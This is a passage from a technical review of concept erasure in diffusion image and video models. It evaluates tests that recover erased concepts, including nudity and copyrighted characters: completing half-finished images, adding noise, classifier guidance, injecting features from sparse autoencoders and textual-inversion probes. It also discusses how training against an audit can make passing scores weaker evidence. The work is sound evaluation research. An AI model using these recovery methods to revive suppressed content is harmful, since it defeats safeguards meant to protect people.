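Drift can be substantial. Saha and colleagues used identical random seeds for the original and edited models and checked whether concepts outside the erased set still appeared. CLIP detected them in 92.2% of the original model's images but in only 53.3% to 66.9% after erasure, depending on the method. The losses were greatest for concepts similar to the erased one. George and colleagues attribute such losses to shared internal representations and use their measure of distance between prompts to find the concepts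 most at risk. This measure averages over random timesteps, so it also does not show when the damage occurs.

The closest published per-step measurement is by Bandara and colleagues, who estimate the harm at each step from the part of the cross-attention signal that is unrelated to the concept. This part is nearly constant across steps, so suppression of equal strength should do about equal harm at every step. This is a prediction based on the original model's attention under prompts related to the concept. They did not measure how far the predictions for unrelated prompts drift at each step.

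Many researchers already compute something close to this comparison when they train an erased model. *AEGIS* describes a common training loss that penalises the difference between the original and erased models' noise predictions on prompts whose results should be preserved, and *VisualErase* uses a similar loss. Each training update evaluates this difference at a known timestep, but training averages the values over all timesteps. Recording them separately for each timestep would show how far the erased model drifts from the original during denoising, with almost no extra computation. Researchers would need to measure this drift on prompts left out of training, because the loss directly reduces it on the prompts it includes.

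## Tests that start from or disturb an unfinished image

An erased model's noise predictions can differ greatly from the original's and still produce an image of the concept. A more direct check is to give the erased model an image in which the concept is already forming and see what it produces. Lu and colleagues ran this test on seven erasure methods applied to Stable Diffusion 1.4, and also tried disturbing the denoising trajectory or steering it back towards the concept. They used 13 concepts: ten objects, such as churches and chainsaws, and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol.

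### Handing over a half-finished image

In the completion test, the original model starts an image from a prompt that names the concept and stops after 5 or 10 of 50 steps. The erased model then runs the remaining steps with the same prompt. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the concept in the finished images. For comparison, it shows how often the erased model drew the concept when it ran all 50 steps itself, and how often it still drew other concepts correctly.

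| Model | Erased model runs all steps | Takes over after 5 steps | Takes over after 10 steps | Other concepts drawn correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 78.0% | 78.0% | – |
| UCE | 4.4% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
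| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

UCE depends heavily on the first few steps. If the original model runs the first ten steps and the edited model runs the other 40, the concept appears about four-fifths as often as it does without any edit. This makes sense because UCE edits the matrices that read the prompt. Lu and colleagues used the empty text as UCE's substitute for the concept, so after the handover the model runs roughly as if it had no prompt. With random sampling, an exact network without a prompt would finish a state as a church with probability $p$, the probability of a church given that state. UCE's completion rates may therefore mostly measure how high $p$ already is after the original model has run for five or ten steps.

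ESD steers away from the concept, so it should redirect some trajectories that UCE doesn't. In the idealised example of churches and barns, it could redirect a trajectory as long as the odds of a church were below 16 to 1. Both versions of ESD do have lower completion rates than UCE. ESD-x loses much of its effect between steps 5 and 10, but ESD-u's rate rises by only 4.4 points, which is hard to distinguish from chance because each rate has a standard deviation of about three points. So ESD-u still acts after the first fifth of generation, and it prevents the concept in about half of the images that would otherwise show it.

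STEREO is trained against inputs that revive the erased concept, and searches for such text inputs rarely succeed against it. It also redirects nearly every image that it receives after five denoising steps. But when it receives images after ten steps, about one in five still shows the concept, so robustness to unusual prompts doesn't guarantee robustness to an unfinished image.

Gradient ascent and task vectors suppress the concept even when the edited model takes over after ten steps. General damage to the model can't fully explain this, because the gradient-ascent model draws other concepts about two-thirds as often as the original model does, but completes the erased one in only 3.2% of cases. The edit clearly affects the erased concept in particular, but may not have removed it. Lu and colleagues trained the model to make larger errors on 500 images of each concept paired with their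 prompts. The completion test presents much the same combination of image and prompt, so the model may have learned to spoil that combination while still being able to draw the concept without the prompt.

A low completion rate shows that the edit's action in the later steps is enough to suppress the concept, though the edit may also act earlier. One could measure the early effect separately by having the erased model begin the image and the original model finish it with a neutral prompt.

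The rates also depend on how strongly the researchers applied each edit. Lu and colleagues trained ESD for 200 updates, and Gandikota and colleagues used 1,000. The table compares particular erased models, so a stronger version of ESD might give different rates.

### What changed since "concealment"

The completion test came before the distinction between avoidance and removal. In *Unlearning or Concealment?*, Sharma, Sarkar and colleagues (2024) ran the original model for a growing share of the steps before switching to the erased model. They measured how similar the results became to the original model's images and how confidently a classifier assigned them to the erased concept.

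In examples from Sharma and colleagues, Van Gogh's style returned after erasure with ESD-x when the original model ran the first 25% of the steps and the erased model ran the rest. The same procedure brought back dragons in the style of the artist Greg Rutkowski after erasure with Ablating Concepts, which maps the erased concept to another one. It did not bring back nudity after erasure with SDD, which trains the model to respond to the concept's name as it would to no prompt. Sharma and colleagues still concluded that existing methods hide concepts by separating them from their prompts.

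They wanted an erased model to have almost no chance of producing the concept from any intermediate state, which is too strict for the final denoising steps. If the state is a nearly clean photograph of a church, a model that removes the remaining noise accurately will produce a church, whether or not it could generate one from scratch.

Lu and colleagues moved the handover earlier, to 10% and 20% of the run, so that the erased model had to generate most of the image. They also compared more methods, some of which almost never completed the concept. "Concealment" still describes UCE well, but it no longer convincingly describes every method.

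### Adding noise along the way

The noise test does not require the original model. The erased model generates an image from the ordinary prompt, but the sampler adds more random noise than usual after each step. In the two-component example, a model that avoids churches pushes every trajectory to the barn side early. The extra noise can move some of them back across the midpoint while either outcome is still possible, and the model may then finish them as churches.

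Lu and colleagues tried 24 noise settings for each prompt and scored only the image that CLIP judged closest to the concept. A classifier recognised the concept in 30.7% of these selected images for ESD-x, 27.7% for ESD-u, 21.9% for UCE, 13.0% for RECE, 11.0% for task vectors, 2.7% for gradient ascent and 1.1% for STEREO. In individual cases, the test recovered a church where searches for text inputs had failed to do so.

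Choosing the best of 24 images inflates these rates. If each image independently has a chance $q$ of showing the concept, the chance that at least one does is

$$1-(1-q)^{24}$$

With $q=1\%$, the chance of producing the concept at least once in 24 independent attempts is 21%, close to the result for UCE. UCE produces the concept in 4.4% of ordinary images, so the noise test alone doesn't show that extra noise makes the concept more likely. The true rate per image in the noise test is probably higher than 1%, because images from the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together and CLIP doesn't always choose the image that the classifier would accept. To isolate the effect of the noise, the ordinary sampler should also get 24 attempts, with the same selection method.

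A comparison of samplers in an appendix to the preprint suggests that extra noise may not be necessary to bring back an erased concept. With an ordinary random sampler, the concept appeared in 13.0% of cases for ESD-u, 20.4% for ESD-x and 16.9% for UCE. If these figures come from single images, random sampling itself causes a good part of the effect. In that case, a concept that seems almost completely erased under deterministic sampling could still appear noticeably often for users who choose a different sampler.

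Lu and colleagues also sketch a proof that added noise gives the concept a probability above zero. The proof assumes that traces of the concept remain in the erased model, so it isn't evidence that they do. The result is also very weak, since Gaussian noise can in principle move the latent anywhere, including to a picture of a church.

### Filling a gap and following a classifier

Another test gives the erased model a picture of the concept with a white square covering the central 19% of its area and asks it to fill the gap. A classifier applied to the whole picture recognised the concept in 77.7% of the original model's results and in 61.7% to 69.1% of the erased models'. These high rates are weak evidence about the erased models, because most of each result came from the picture the model was given.

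CLIP scores for the square alone are more useful. The original model scored 29.5, UCE 26.9, task vectors 25.9, gradient ascent 24.8, ESD-u 23.9 and STEREO 22.7. In one example, the task-vector model restored a recognisable part of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*, although it had resisted both the completion test and searches for text inputs. ESD-u scored lower than gradient ascent but had a much higher completion rate, so the two tests don't measure the same ability. It would help to know the score of a square filled with something unrelated, since unrelated content also scores above zero.

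The published version of the study adds a test with classifier guidance. Lu and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise the concept in noisy latents. At each step, they adjust the latent to raise the classifier's confidence, and the erased model continues from there. The results below come from a third-party summary of the paper. According to that summary, the test searched 24 guidance strengths, so selection may inflate these rates too.

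| Method | Added noise | Classifier guidance | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 21.9% | 45.6% | 75.6% |
| ESD-x | 30.7% | 47.8% | 73.3% |
| RECE | 13.0% | 33.3% | 36.7% |
| Task vector | 11.0% | 30.2% | 35.1% |
| STEREO | 1.1% | 5.8% | 20.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 2.7% | 3.7% | 4.1% |

With both interventions, UCE and ESD-x produced the concept almost as often as the original model did. With task vectors, the model completed only 6.1% of the half-finished images, but classifier guidance brought the concept back in 30.2% of cases.

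The classifier has learned what the concept looks like, so it could be supplying knowledge that the erased model lacks. The 3.7% result for gradient ascent shows that a classifier can't add the concept to every model's images. But the gradient ascent model is also the worst at drawing other concepts, and a less damaged model that had never learned the concept might follow the classifier better.

### The case for two types of erasure

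Lu and colleagues' strongest evidence for avoidance comes from UCE and ESD-x. Both methods suppress the concept under ordinary conditions, but the original prompt produces it again when the denoising trajectory starts closer to the concept, when the sampler adds noise, or when a classifier guides the trajectory toward it. Together, these results would be hard to explain if the edits had destroyed the weights that generate the concept.

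They see further support in how the images changed as each edit grew stronger. Under gradient ascent and task vectors, the images kept moving towards a consistent replacement, while under ESD the change soon levelled off and the images varied more. If guidance is intact, the prompt should still steer the image towards where the concept used to be, so the model would produce something nearby that it can still generate. If the edit disrupts guidance, the prompt no longer steers the image towards anything specific, and the images should vary as they do without a prompt.

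The training objectives could also explain part of this pattern. ESD trains towards a fixed target, so its effect should level off as the model gets close. Gradient ascent keeps increasing the model's error and has no such target. A task vector is a direction in weight space, and a larger edit moves the weights further along it. The outputs could therefore level off under ESD and keep changing under the other two methods even if all three left the same amount of knowledge in the model.

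There is much less evidence that erasure methods remove a concept than that they steer the model away from it. Gradient ascent is the only method that rarely generates the erased concept in the completion, noise and classifier tests, but it also does the most damage to other concepts. Task vectors appear to remove the concept in the completion test but only to avoid it under classifier guidance. STEREO resists the noise test but still generates the concept when completing some images that the original model has denoised for ten steps. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the division between removal and avoidance isn't absolute.

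Removing a concept should also reduce its *unconditional* likelihood, which is how likely the model is to generate it without a prompt. The completion and noise tests measure this only indirectly because their prompts name the concept. A direct estimate would require generating a great many images without prompts, since most concepts rarely appear in such images. Completing half-finished images with an empty prompt would give an approximation with less computation.

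Experiments that change the model's weights also suggest that erased models avoid a concept rather than lose it. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) reports that, across six erasure methods, small further updates often bring an erased concept back. But one of its two tests retrains the model on a few images of the concept, which can also teach a model a concept it has never seen. Recovery in that test therefore supports avoidance only if the erased model learns the concept faster than a model that was never trained on it.

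Even the evidence for avoidance covers a limited range of concepts. Lu and colleagues tested objects and styles in one version of Stable Diffusion, and note that actions, relationships and abstract ideas such as violence may behave differently. They didn't test nudity, which may be the concept developers most often want to erase.

### Does the unfinished image supply the concept?

The main objection to the completion test is that the original model has already put the concept into the image. A network trained without images of churches may still be able to continue walls, windows and a pointed roof. If the unfinished image contains enough of these, finishing the church may require only a general ability to remove noise. *Do Concept Replacement Techniques Really Erase Unacceptable Concepts?* (2025) notes a similar problem with generation that starts from a real image with noise added, since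 the network then has information about that image.

The objection does not hold for an ideal denoiser trained only on barns, because it would turn even an unfinished image that resembles a church into a barn. But real networks generalise beyond their training images, and no theory gives the noise level at which they stop doing so.

The objection is less serious for the study's early handovers than it would be for a nearly finished picture. Under Stable Diffusion's usual schedule, noise makes up about 99% of the variance of the unfinished image after 5 of 50 steps and about 96% after 10. Models erased with gradient ascent, task vectors or STEREO each turn at least 96% of the images away from the concept when they take over after five steps, so the unfinished image doesn't force every network to complete the concept. But these models may be actively suppressing the concept, which a model that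 had never learned it would not do.

Searching for the concept in the starting noise raises the same question. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues, 2024) found starting noise from which models edited by nine different methods could still produce good pictures of erased concepts. The paper defines memory as the ability to generate an image or concept, even if that ability comes from generalisation. This definition is reasonable for testing whether the model can produce the concept at all, but it doesn't distinguish a remembered church from one the model assembles from general knowledge.

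Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *TINA+* that an unconstrained search for starting noise can make even a network with random weights reproduce the target concept. Such a network has learned nothing, so the search must have supplied the picture. They then penalised trajectories whose latents had far less energy than normal diffusion would give them. The penalty suppressed the false recoveries, but the search still recovered concepts from erased models.

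A random network is a useful control for checking whether a test itself adds the concept to the input. In the completion test, it can't show whether a model relies on knowledge of the concept or on general denoising skill, because a random network has neither.

### Controls that would answer the objection

The most informative control would be a model that denoises well but was never trained on the concept. Researchers would train the same kind of network on the same data without churches, then use it to complete the same half-finished images of churches that the erased model was given. As a baseline, they would also complete these images using the original model with a neutral prompt.

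Suppose that, after a handover at step 10, the model without churches in its training data finishes 25% of the images as churches and the original model with a neutral prompt finishes 65%. These are invented numbers, but they show how the controls would change the interpretation:

| Completion rate of the erased model | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| 62% | It finishes churches almost as well as the original does without the concept's name. |
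| 27% | This test can't distinguish it from a model that never learned churches. |
| 3% | It steers away from churches or damages them. |

The last row matters for gradient ascent, whose low completion rate may be weaker evidence of removal than it looks, because a model that had simply lost the concept might complete more churches. A rate far below that of the never-trained model would suggest active suppression, and the researchers would then need to check whether it disappears with an empty prompt.

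Retraining a large model for this purpose is expensive, and filters miss some images, as the nudity that remained in Stable Diffusion 2.0 shows. Smaller models trained on fully labelled images would be more practical. Researchers could also invent an object, teach it to a copy of Stable Diffusion, and erase it from that copy. The untouched original would be the model that never learned the object. The copy as it was before erasure would begin the images, and the erased copy and the original would each finish them. A recently taught object may be easier to erase than one the model learned in its main training, so success with invented objects wouldn't guarantee success with churches.

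The same models should also finish images of unrelated objects. If the church-erased model completes only half as many French horns as the original does, part of its low rate for churches comes from general damage. Repeating the test at many handover points would show where the never-trained model stops being a useful control. Near the end of generation, any competent denoiser will return the church, so the erased and never-trained models should give similar rates there even if the erasure removed nothing. The comparison is most informative at the earliest handovers where the original model, given a neutral prompt, still finishes most images as churches and the never-trained model finishes few as churches.

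## Tests that look for the concept inside the erased model's activations

A completion test gives the erased model an unfinished picture of the concept. A narrower test changes only some activations inside the network and keeps the starting noise, prompt and weights fixed. If a small change at a few layers brings the concept back, the rest of the network can still turn that change into a picture of the concept. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of this kind, SAE-Audit, for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

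### Restoring a weakened response

Shi and colleagues tested 13 concepts: four objects, four artistic styles, four copyrighted characters or logos, and nudity. They erased each with six methods: ESD-x, ESD-u, UCE, MACE, SDErasure and SPEED, a closed-form method that edits the value matrices in cross-attention. For each concept they wrote 20 pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as a cat and a dog on the same city sidewalk, and ran each pair with ten random seeds.

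To ensure that there was something to recover, they counted a case only if the original model drew a cat for the cat prompt and none for the dog prompt, and the erased model drew no cat for the cat prompt. In 21% of all cases, the original model met its conditions but the erased model still drew the concept. Eleven of the 78 combinations of concept and method had too few usable cases, which left 67.

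For each combination, the researchers chose three of the U-Net's 38 blocks, all of which respond strongly to the concept in the original model. At each block, they trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) only on the original model's activations, so the erasure edit did not influence its features. They then used the SAE to analyse the activations of both models.

For each feature $i$, they subtracted its activation under the dog prompt from its activation under the cat prompt. Let $\mu_i^N$ be the average difference in the original model, $s_i$ its standard deviation across cases, and $\mu_i^E$ the average difference in the erased model. Leaving out small constants that prevent division by zero, the score is

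$$A_i=\frac{|\mu_i^N|}{s_i},\qquad R_i=\min\!\Big(1,\max\!\Big(0,\frac{\mu_i^E}{\mu_i^N}\Big)\Big),\qquad V_i=A_i(1-R_i)$$

$A_i$ measures how reliably the feature responds to cats in the original model, and $R_i$ is the share of that response left after erasure. Suppose two features both have $A_i=4$. If one keeps 10% of its response and the other keeps 90%, their scores are 3.6 and 0.4. The researchers selected the ten highest-scoring features at each block, 30 in total.

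They then made a list $\pi$ that contains $\mu_i^N$ for the selected features and zero for all others. While the erased model generates an image, they add the corresponding direction to its activations $h$:

$$h'=h+\alpha\,\sigma\odot(W_{dec}\,\pi)$$

The columns of $W_{dec}$ are the features' directions, $\sigma$ converts them to the scale of the layer, $\odot$ is elementwise multiplication, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The method adds the same vector at every step and image location, for every prompt and seed, but only in the prediction made with the prompt. Whatever the SAE cannot reconstruct stays in the activations, so its reconstruction errors don't damage the image.

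The researchers chose $\alpha$ on one group of scenes and tested the result on another group, which they had not used to find the direction. As a control, they assigned the same values to other features chosen at random. They counted a concept as recovered if its detector scores were significantly higher than with random features and the share of images passing the detector's threshold was at least 20 percentage points higher.

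### Objects return more often than styles

Shi and colleagues ran the whole audit twice, because there are two reasonable ways to choose the blocks. One favours blocks whose response to the concept varies little between cases, and the other favours blocks whose response is large compared with their usual activity. The table shows how often the detector found the concept with the selected features and with random ones:

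| Concept and erasure method | Most consistent blocks: selected / random | Largest-response blocks: selected / random |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, UCE | 76% / 0% | 68% / 0% |
| Cat, SDErasure | 81% / 6% | 6% / 0% |
| Bicycle, ESD-x | 18% / 11% | 100% / 0% |
| Bicycle, SDErasure | 81% / 44% | 100% / 44% |
| Nudity, ESD-u | 8% / 0% | 48% / 0% |
| Nudity, MACE | 35% / 0% | 77% / 0% |
| Seurat, ESD-x | 0% / 0% | 94% / 0% |
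| Monet, all six methods | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The audit recovered the concept in 22 of the 67 combinations when it used the most consistent blocks and in 37 when it used the largest-response blocks. At least one version succeeded in 40 combinations. These included 26 of the 28 for objects and nudity, but only 14 of the 39 for styles and copyrighted content. The total of 40 somewhat overstates the audit's success, because it takes the better of two attempts on the same test scenes.

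Seurat's style is the exception, returning in 55% to 94% of images with the largest-response blocks, depending on the erasure method. Monet's style never returned, but the Monet detector recognised it in fewer than half of the original model's images, so it could easily have missed a partial recovery.

SDErasure chooses training steps for each concept, but the audit found no sign that this removes concepts more deeply than training on all steps, as ESD-u does. The audit recovered seven of the ten concepts it could test under SDErasure, including all four objects, compared with five of 13 under ESD-u. Van Gogh, Stormtroopers and nudity had too few usable cases to test under SDErasure, mainly because the erased model still drew them so often.

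The bicycle result rests on only 16 test cases, of which 13 passed with the selected features and seven with random ones. SDErasure's bicycle-free images already had an average detector score of 0.40, not far below the threshold of 0.6, so many kinds of disturbance could push them over it. This suggests that the erasure is shallow, but it also makes the recovery less specific to the selected features.

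The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the steps each method trains on, because the methods edit different layers. Shi and colleagues used a version of SDErasure that edits only cross-attention, while ESD-u edits only the other layers. Miao and colleagues, who developed SDErasure, also update other attention layers when they erase explicit content. The choice of layers could easily affect the results more than the choice of steps.

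### Early and late injection

In an earlier set of 72 audits, Shi and colleagues also added the direction during only half of the 50 steps. On average, the concept appeared in 24% of images when they added it at every step, 19% when they added it only in the first half and 9% when they added it only in the second. This agrees with the evidence from prompt switching that much of an image's content becomes fixed early.

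For Seurat, the order was reversed in six of seven audits, and injection during the second half worked better. Under ESD-x, with the largest-response blocks, injection during the second half produced his style in 88% of images, compared with 6% for the first half. This is presumably because small dots can still be added after a picture's layout is settled. However, comparing two halves is too coarse to locate a critical window. It also shows when the supplied direction works best, which may not be when the erasure edit acts.

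The audit could also misidentify weakened features because each model follows its own trajectory. A cat feature could be weak in the erased model simply because that model is already drawing a wall. To check this for cats under UCE, the researchers gave both models the original model's noisy latents, with the same timesteps and text vectors. The selected features still kept only about 3% to 13% of their original response, depending on the block, so UCE weakens these responses even when both models receive the same input.

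But a new selection based on these identical inputs shared only eight of its 30 features with the old one. The list of weakened features depends heavily on which states the researcher compares, so it doesn't reliably show what UCE changed. Shi and colleagues did not generate images with the new selection.

### New scenes and human judges

Shi and colleagues describe their main results as exploratory because they had seen some test results before finalising parts of the design. They therefore rebuilt the audit for cats under UCE and fixed every setting before generating 48 images from six new groups of scenes. This time they kept all cases, including those where the original model did not produce a recognisable cat.

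The detector found a cat in seven of the 48 images with the selected features and in none with random features. It found a cat in only 21 of the original model's images, which explains part of the drop from 76%, but seven is still only a third of 21. The difference of about 15 points between selected and random features is also below the 20 points that the researchers had required for a recovery. The selected features do have an effect, but the main table probably overstates its size.

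Human ratings were more favourable. Three people rated 20 images per condition, again for cats under UCE. By majority vote, 12 of the images made with the selected features showed a recognisable cat, compared with two for random features and 18 for the original model. For ten of the 20 images made with the selected features, at least two raters also found that the rest of the scene matched the prompt.

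A small trial on FLUX.1-schnell, a newer image generator, was less convincing. After the researchers erased the English springer, a dog breed, the detector found it in six of 48 images without intervention, eight when the intervention used random features and 11 when it used the selected ones.

### Fur without a cat

A detector can report a concept when the image contains only its texture. Many detectors choose the best label from a fixed list without checking that the parts form one complete object. The injection makes texture-only images likely because it adds the same direction everywhere, which can make every region more cat-like but doesn't specify where the ears or the tail should go.

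Some images were full of fur but contained no cat, though these mostly scored too low to count as recoveries. Bicycles were a bigger problem. With the largest-response blocks, pieces of bicycle frame filled so much of the image that the same detector, which also recognises people, found a person in only 1% of cases, although every prompt asked for one. The 100% recovery rate for bicycles under ESD-x is therefore a poor measure of how often the model drew the requested scene.

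For Seurat, the researchers tested the detector by adding the label "a pointillist painting". The share of images that passed as Seurat fell from 94% to 19% under ESD-x, but only from 88% to 75% for the original model. The injection seems to have restored pointillist dots more than Seurat's own style. For Van Gogh, some images were almost uniformly orange but still scored high, just below the strict threshold, because none of the detector's other four labels fitted better.

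To screen for such cases, Shi and colleagues used CLIP embeddings to check that each recovered image stayed reasonably similar to the erased model's picture of the same scene. Of the 40 recovered combinations, 31 passed, including all five for Seurat. This check can therefore show that an image keeps the scene, but not that its style is really Seurat's.

### What the controls rule out

Adding random features to the activations brought the concept back in only about 2% of images on average, so disturbing the activations cannot by itself explain most recoveries. Directions made for another concept, adjusted to the same strength, produced the target concept in about 4%. Recovery therefore depends on what is added as well as how much.

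Another control used features that respond to the concept but had kept their response after erasure. With the most consistent blocks, strengthening these features recovered the concept in 4% of images, compared with 22% for the weakened features. This supports the idea that the weakened responses matter. But on the new cat scenes, features chosen by the importance score from *SAeUron* brought back 21 cats out of 48, while the weakened features brought back only eight. That score doesn't measure whether erasure weakened a feature, so a researcher can find an effective direction without knowing what the edit changed.

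None of these controls shows that the erased model still stores the concept. The selected direction comes from the original model's response to cats, so this test, like completion tests, may itself supply the concept it is meant to detect. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The edit may have weakened the concept, the injection may bypass the part that the edit blocked, or the network may build the concept from the information in the direction.

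Their tests on other prompts show that the direction carries a good deal of information and can produce a cat even when the prompt doesn't ask for one. When they added an earlier version of the cat direction while a cat-erased model was generating dogs, a detector found cats in 29 of 40 images, compared with three for random features. With truck prompts, it found cats in only five of 40 images, so the direction works better when the model is already generating something similar to a cat.

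A reasonable counterargument is that the direction cannot contain the layout of a cat, because it has at most 1,280 numbers per block and is identical at every location. When people recognise a whole cat in the result, the network must have supplied the arrangement of its parts. But the network can also generate dogs and foxes, and what it learned about them might be enough to arrange the parts of a cat.

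The control with an invented object would help here, as it would for completion tests. The researcher would take the object's direction from the copy before erasure and add it to both the erased copy and the model that never learned the object. If only the erased copy drew the object, that would be much stronger evidence of remaining knowledge than a comparison with random features.

### What a null result means

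If the concept doesn't return, this shows only that a particular direction, at particular blocks and strengths, was not enough to recover it. For example, the audit recovered nudity under ESD-u in 8% of images with one choice of blocks and 48% with the other.

The finding that Monet's style was apparently erased is no more reliable. Shi and colleagues also tried adding the whole average difference between activations with and without the style, instead of a few SAE features. Under ESD-u, this brought Monet's brushwork back in 88% of images, so their SAE features may describe styles badly. In other tests, methods with more access, such as those that could use reference images or change the model's weights, recovered several concepts the audit had missed.

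In five selected cases, the researchers also copied the original model's complete activations into the chosen blocks at every step. This failed in the same two cases as the SAE direction, Van Gogh under ESD-x and nudity under ESD-u. The choice of features cannot explain these failures, because the copied activations included every feature. The failures show that the concept could not reach the image through those blocks, but they are only weak evidence about the rest of the network.

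### Recovering concepts in video models

In *PROBE*, Xie, Zhang and Liu (2026) looked for erased concepts that remain in text-to-video models. They left the erased model's weights and activations alone and trained only a few artificial word vectors, used as input, to help the model reconstruct the original model's videos of the concept. PROBE therefore measures what the network can do in response to a new input, and doesn't locate the concept in its activations.

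Its training loss combines the usual error in predicting the noise with a second term that compares the predicted clean video with the reference. Xie and colleagues argue that the second term keeps the vectors from learning things that merely accompany the concept, such as grass around a dog. The term may also help by giving more weight to the early steps, when the coarse content forms, because the same error in the predicted noise changes the predicted clean video most in those steps.

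Xie and colleagues tested three erasure methods on three video models. NegPrompt uses a negative prompt, SAFREE steers activations during generation, and T2VUnlearning changes the weights. The table gives the nudity rate reported by a detector before and after PROBE:

| Video model | Original | NegPrompt | SAFREE | T2VUnlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-2B | 56.1% | 42.8% → 56.2% | 35.2% → 56.2% | 19.6% → 28.9% |
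| CogVideoX-5B | 56.1% | 47.1% → 61.8% | 38.5% → 58.3% | 11.1% → 12.4% |
| Wan2.2-5B | 67.3% | 56.1% → 65.3% | 45.8% → 51.7% | 18.6% → 31.3% |

NegPrompt and SAFREE leave all weights unchanged, so the concept remains, as expected. Only the T2VUnlearning results test removal, and they range from almost no recovery to a clear increase. For objects in CogVideoX-2B, PROBE raised average recognition after T2VUnlearning only from 7.4% to 10.3%, compared with 56.2% in the original model.

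The detector's results and human ratings didn't always agree. For NegPrompt on CogVideoX-5B, the detected nudity rate rose from 47.1% to 61.8%, while the average human rating fell from 1.42 to 1.31.

Xie and colleagues overstate their case when they argue that any recovered concept must come from the frozen weights. PROBE adapts textual inversion, which people also use to make a model draw a particular new subject without changing its weights. The trained vectors carry information from the reference videos, and the network may assemble the concept from related concepts it has learned. The researchers would need to run PROBE on a model that never learned the concept to tell these possibilities apart.

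They are more careful about failures at first, writing that a failure shows resistance to this kind of probing but doesn't prove removal. Yet when PROBE failed to restore Donald Trump's face in CogVideoX-5B, they interpreted the result as a sign of near-complete removal, which is a less safe interpretation.

In video, a concept may also be absent from the first frames of the finished video and appear in later ones, which Xie and colleagues call temporal re-emergence. With NegPrompt and SAFREE, nudity scores drifted upwards over the frames even without PROBE. The drift seems small, since for NegPrompt on CogVideoX-2B the variance between frames was 0.0001, or a standard deviation of 0.01 around an average score of 0.26.

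### Training against the audit

Developers can train models to pass an existing audit. *No Concept Escapes the Audit* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called Auditing-Aware Unlearning for Verifiable Concept Erasure (AVCE). Its main evaluation is the test by Sharma and colleagues in which the erased model continues denoising a partly denoised image. The test gives a retrieval score, where higher means better erasure, and a confidence score, where lower is better.

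AVCE first searches for text vectors that still evoke the concept. It then edits the cross-attention weights around those vectors and weakens the directions in self-attention that respond to the concept's visual features. Finally, it trains both kinds of layer further with what Deng and colleagues call auditing losses. These are the results for erasing several objects from SDXL, which drew them in 87.2% of images before the edits:

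| Method | Object recognised under ordinary prompts | Retrieval score (higher is better) | Confidence score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACE | 64.3% | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| AdvUnlearn | 69.3% | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| STEREO | 72.2% | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| AVCE | 8.2% | 0.82 | 0.18 |

In this experiment, the models erased with the older methods still drew the concepts in about two thirds of ordinary images, so the concepts were hardly hidden, although Deng and colleagues take these methods' low retrieval scores as evidence that concepts remain hidden in the network. SAE-Audit would have excluded most cases in which the model still drew the concept at the start. The table shows that AVCE erased several objects at once much better than the other methods, but it is weak evidence about what a successful erasure leaves behind.

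Deng and colleagues used the audit's signal to train AVCE, which may make AVCE's good scores on the audit weaker evidence that the concept is gone. How much weaker depends on how much easier the training makes it for a model to pass while keeping the concept. As an invented example, suppose that 20% of erased models have lost the concept and that 90% of those pass the audit. If only 10% of the others pass, a pass raises the probability of removal from 20% to 69%. If training against the audit lets 70% of the others pass, a pass raises it only to 24%. A high score can therefore lose most of its value as evidence even if it was measured correctly. A failure remains informative, perhaps even more so, because the model failed despite being trained on the audit's signal.

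STEREO's training against text inputs did not carry over well to half-finished images. In the experiments by Lu and colleagues, STEREO still completed some of them.

AVCE's training overlaps with its audit less directly than the name suggests, because the published losses contain neither of the two scores. One loss temporarily restores the original cross-attention weights and trains the self-attention layers until the concept's name has the same effect as an empty prompt. This limits the effect of the prompt but doesn't constrain how the model completes a half-finished image of a church without one. The loss therefore doesn't guarantee a good completion score, so such a score still counts as some evidence.

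This evidence would be stronger alongside tests that weren't used in training. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions rest on one auditing protocol and three kinds of prompt search, and AVCE already prepares for prompt searches by searching for text vectors. Adding noise along the trajectory or injecting SAE directions would be a more independent check. The researchers would have to choose the blocks, directions and strengths only after training had finished, and keep them out of any later training.

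## Estimating how likely an erased concept is to return

Recovery tests show whether some intervention brings a concept back. A developer who releases an erased model also needs to know how often the concept will return in ordinary use. With random sampling the probability is hardly ever exactly zero, and a successful recovery gives little information about how small it is. Rusanovsky and colleagues, for example, found that the starting noises that lead to erased concepts are quite likely under the Gaussian distribution from which samplers draw. But a starting noise in Stable Diffusion has 16,384 values, and with so many values nearly all random draws are about equally likely. Finding one ordinary-looking noise that produces a church therefore doesn't show whether one noise in ten does so or one in a billion.

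### Counting concepts in ordinary samples

The simplest estimate is the leak rate, the share of an erased model's generated images in which a detector still finds the concept. Zhu (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Attacks*, generated 1,500 images with each of several erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and calculated an exact 95% confidence interval for each leak rate by the Clopper–Pearson method. Such an interval runs from the rate at which a count this high or higher would occur only 2.5% of the time to the rate at which a count this low or lower would be equally rare. After RECE had erased nudity, the detector flagged 21 of 1,500 images, or 1.4%, with an interval of 0.9% to 2.1%.

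If the detector flags nothing, the upper end $p$ solves

$$(1-p)^{1500}=0.025,\qquad p\approx0.0025$$

Zero detections in 1,500 images therefore put the limit at about 0.25%. The common shortcut of dividing three by the number of images gives 0.2%, because it puts the whole 5% risk on the upper end. A service that made a million such images could still produce about 2,500 with the concept. To lower the limit to 0.01%, a researcher would need about 37,000 images with no detections.

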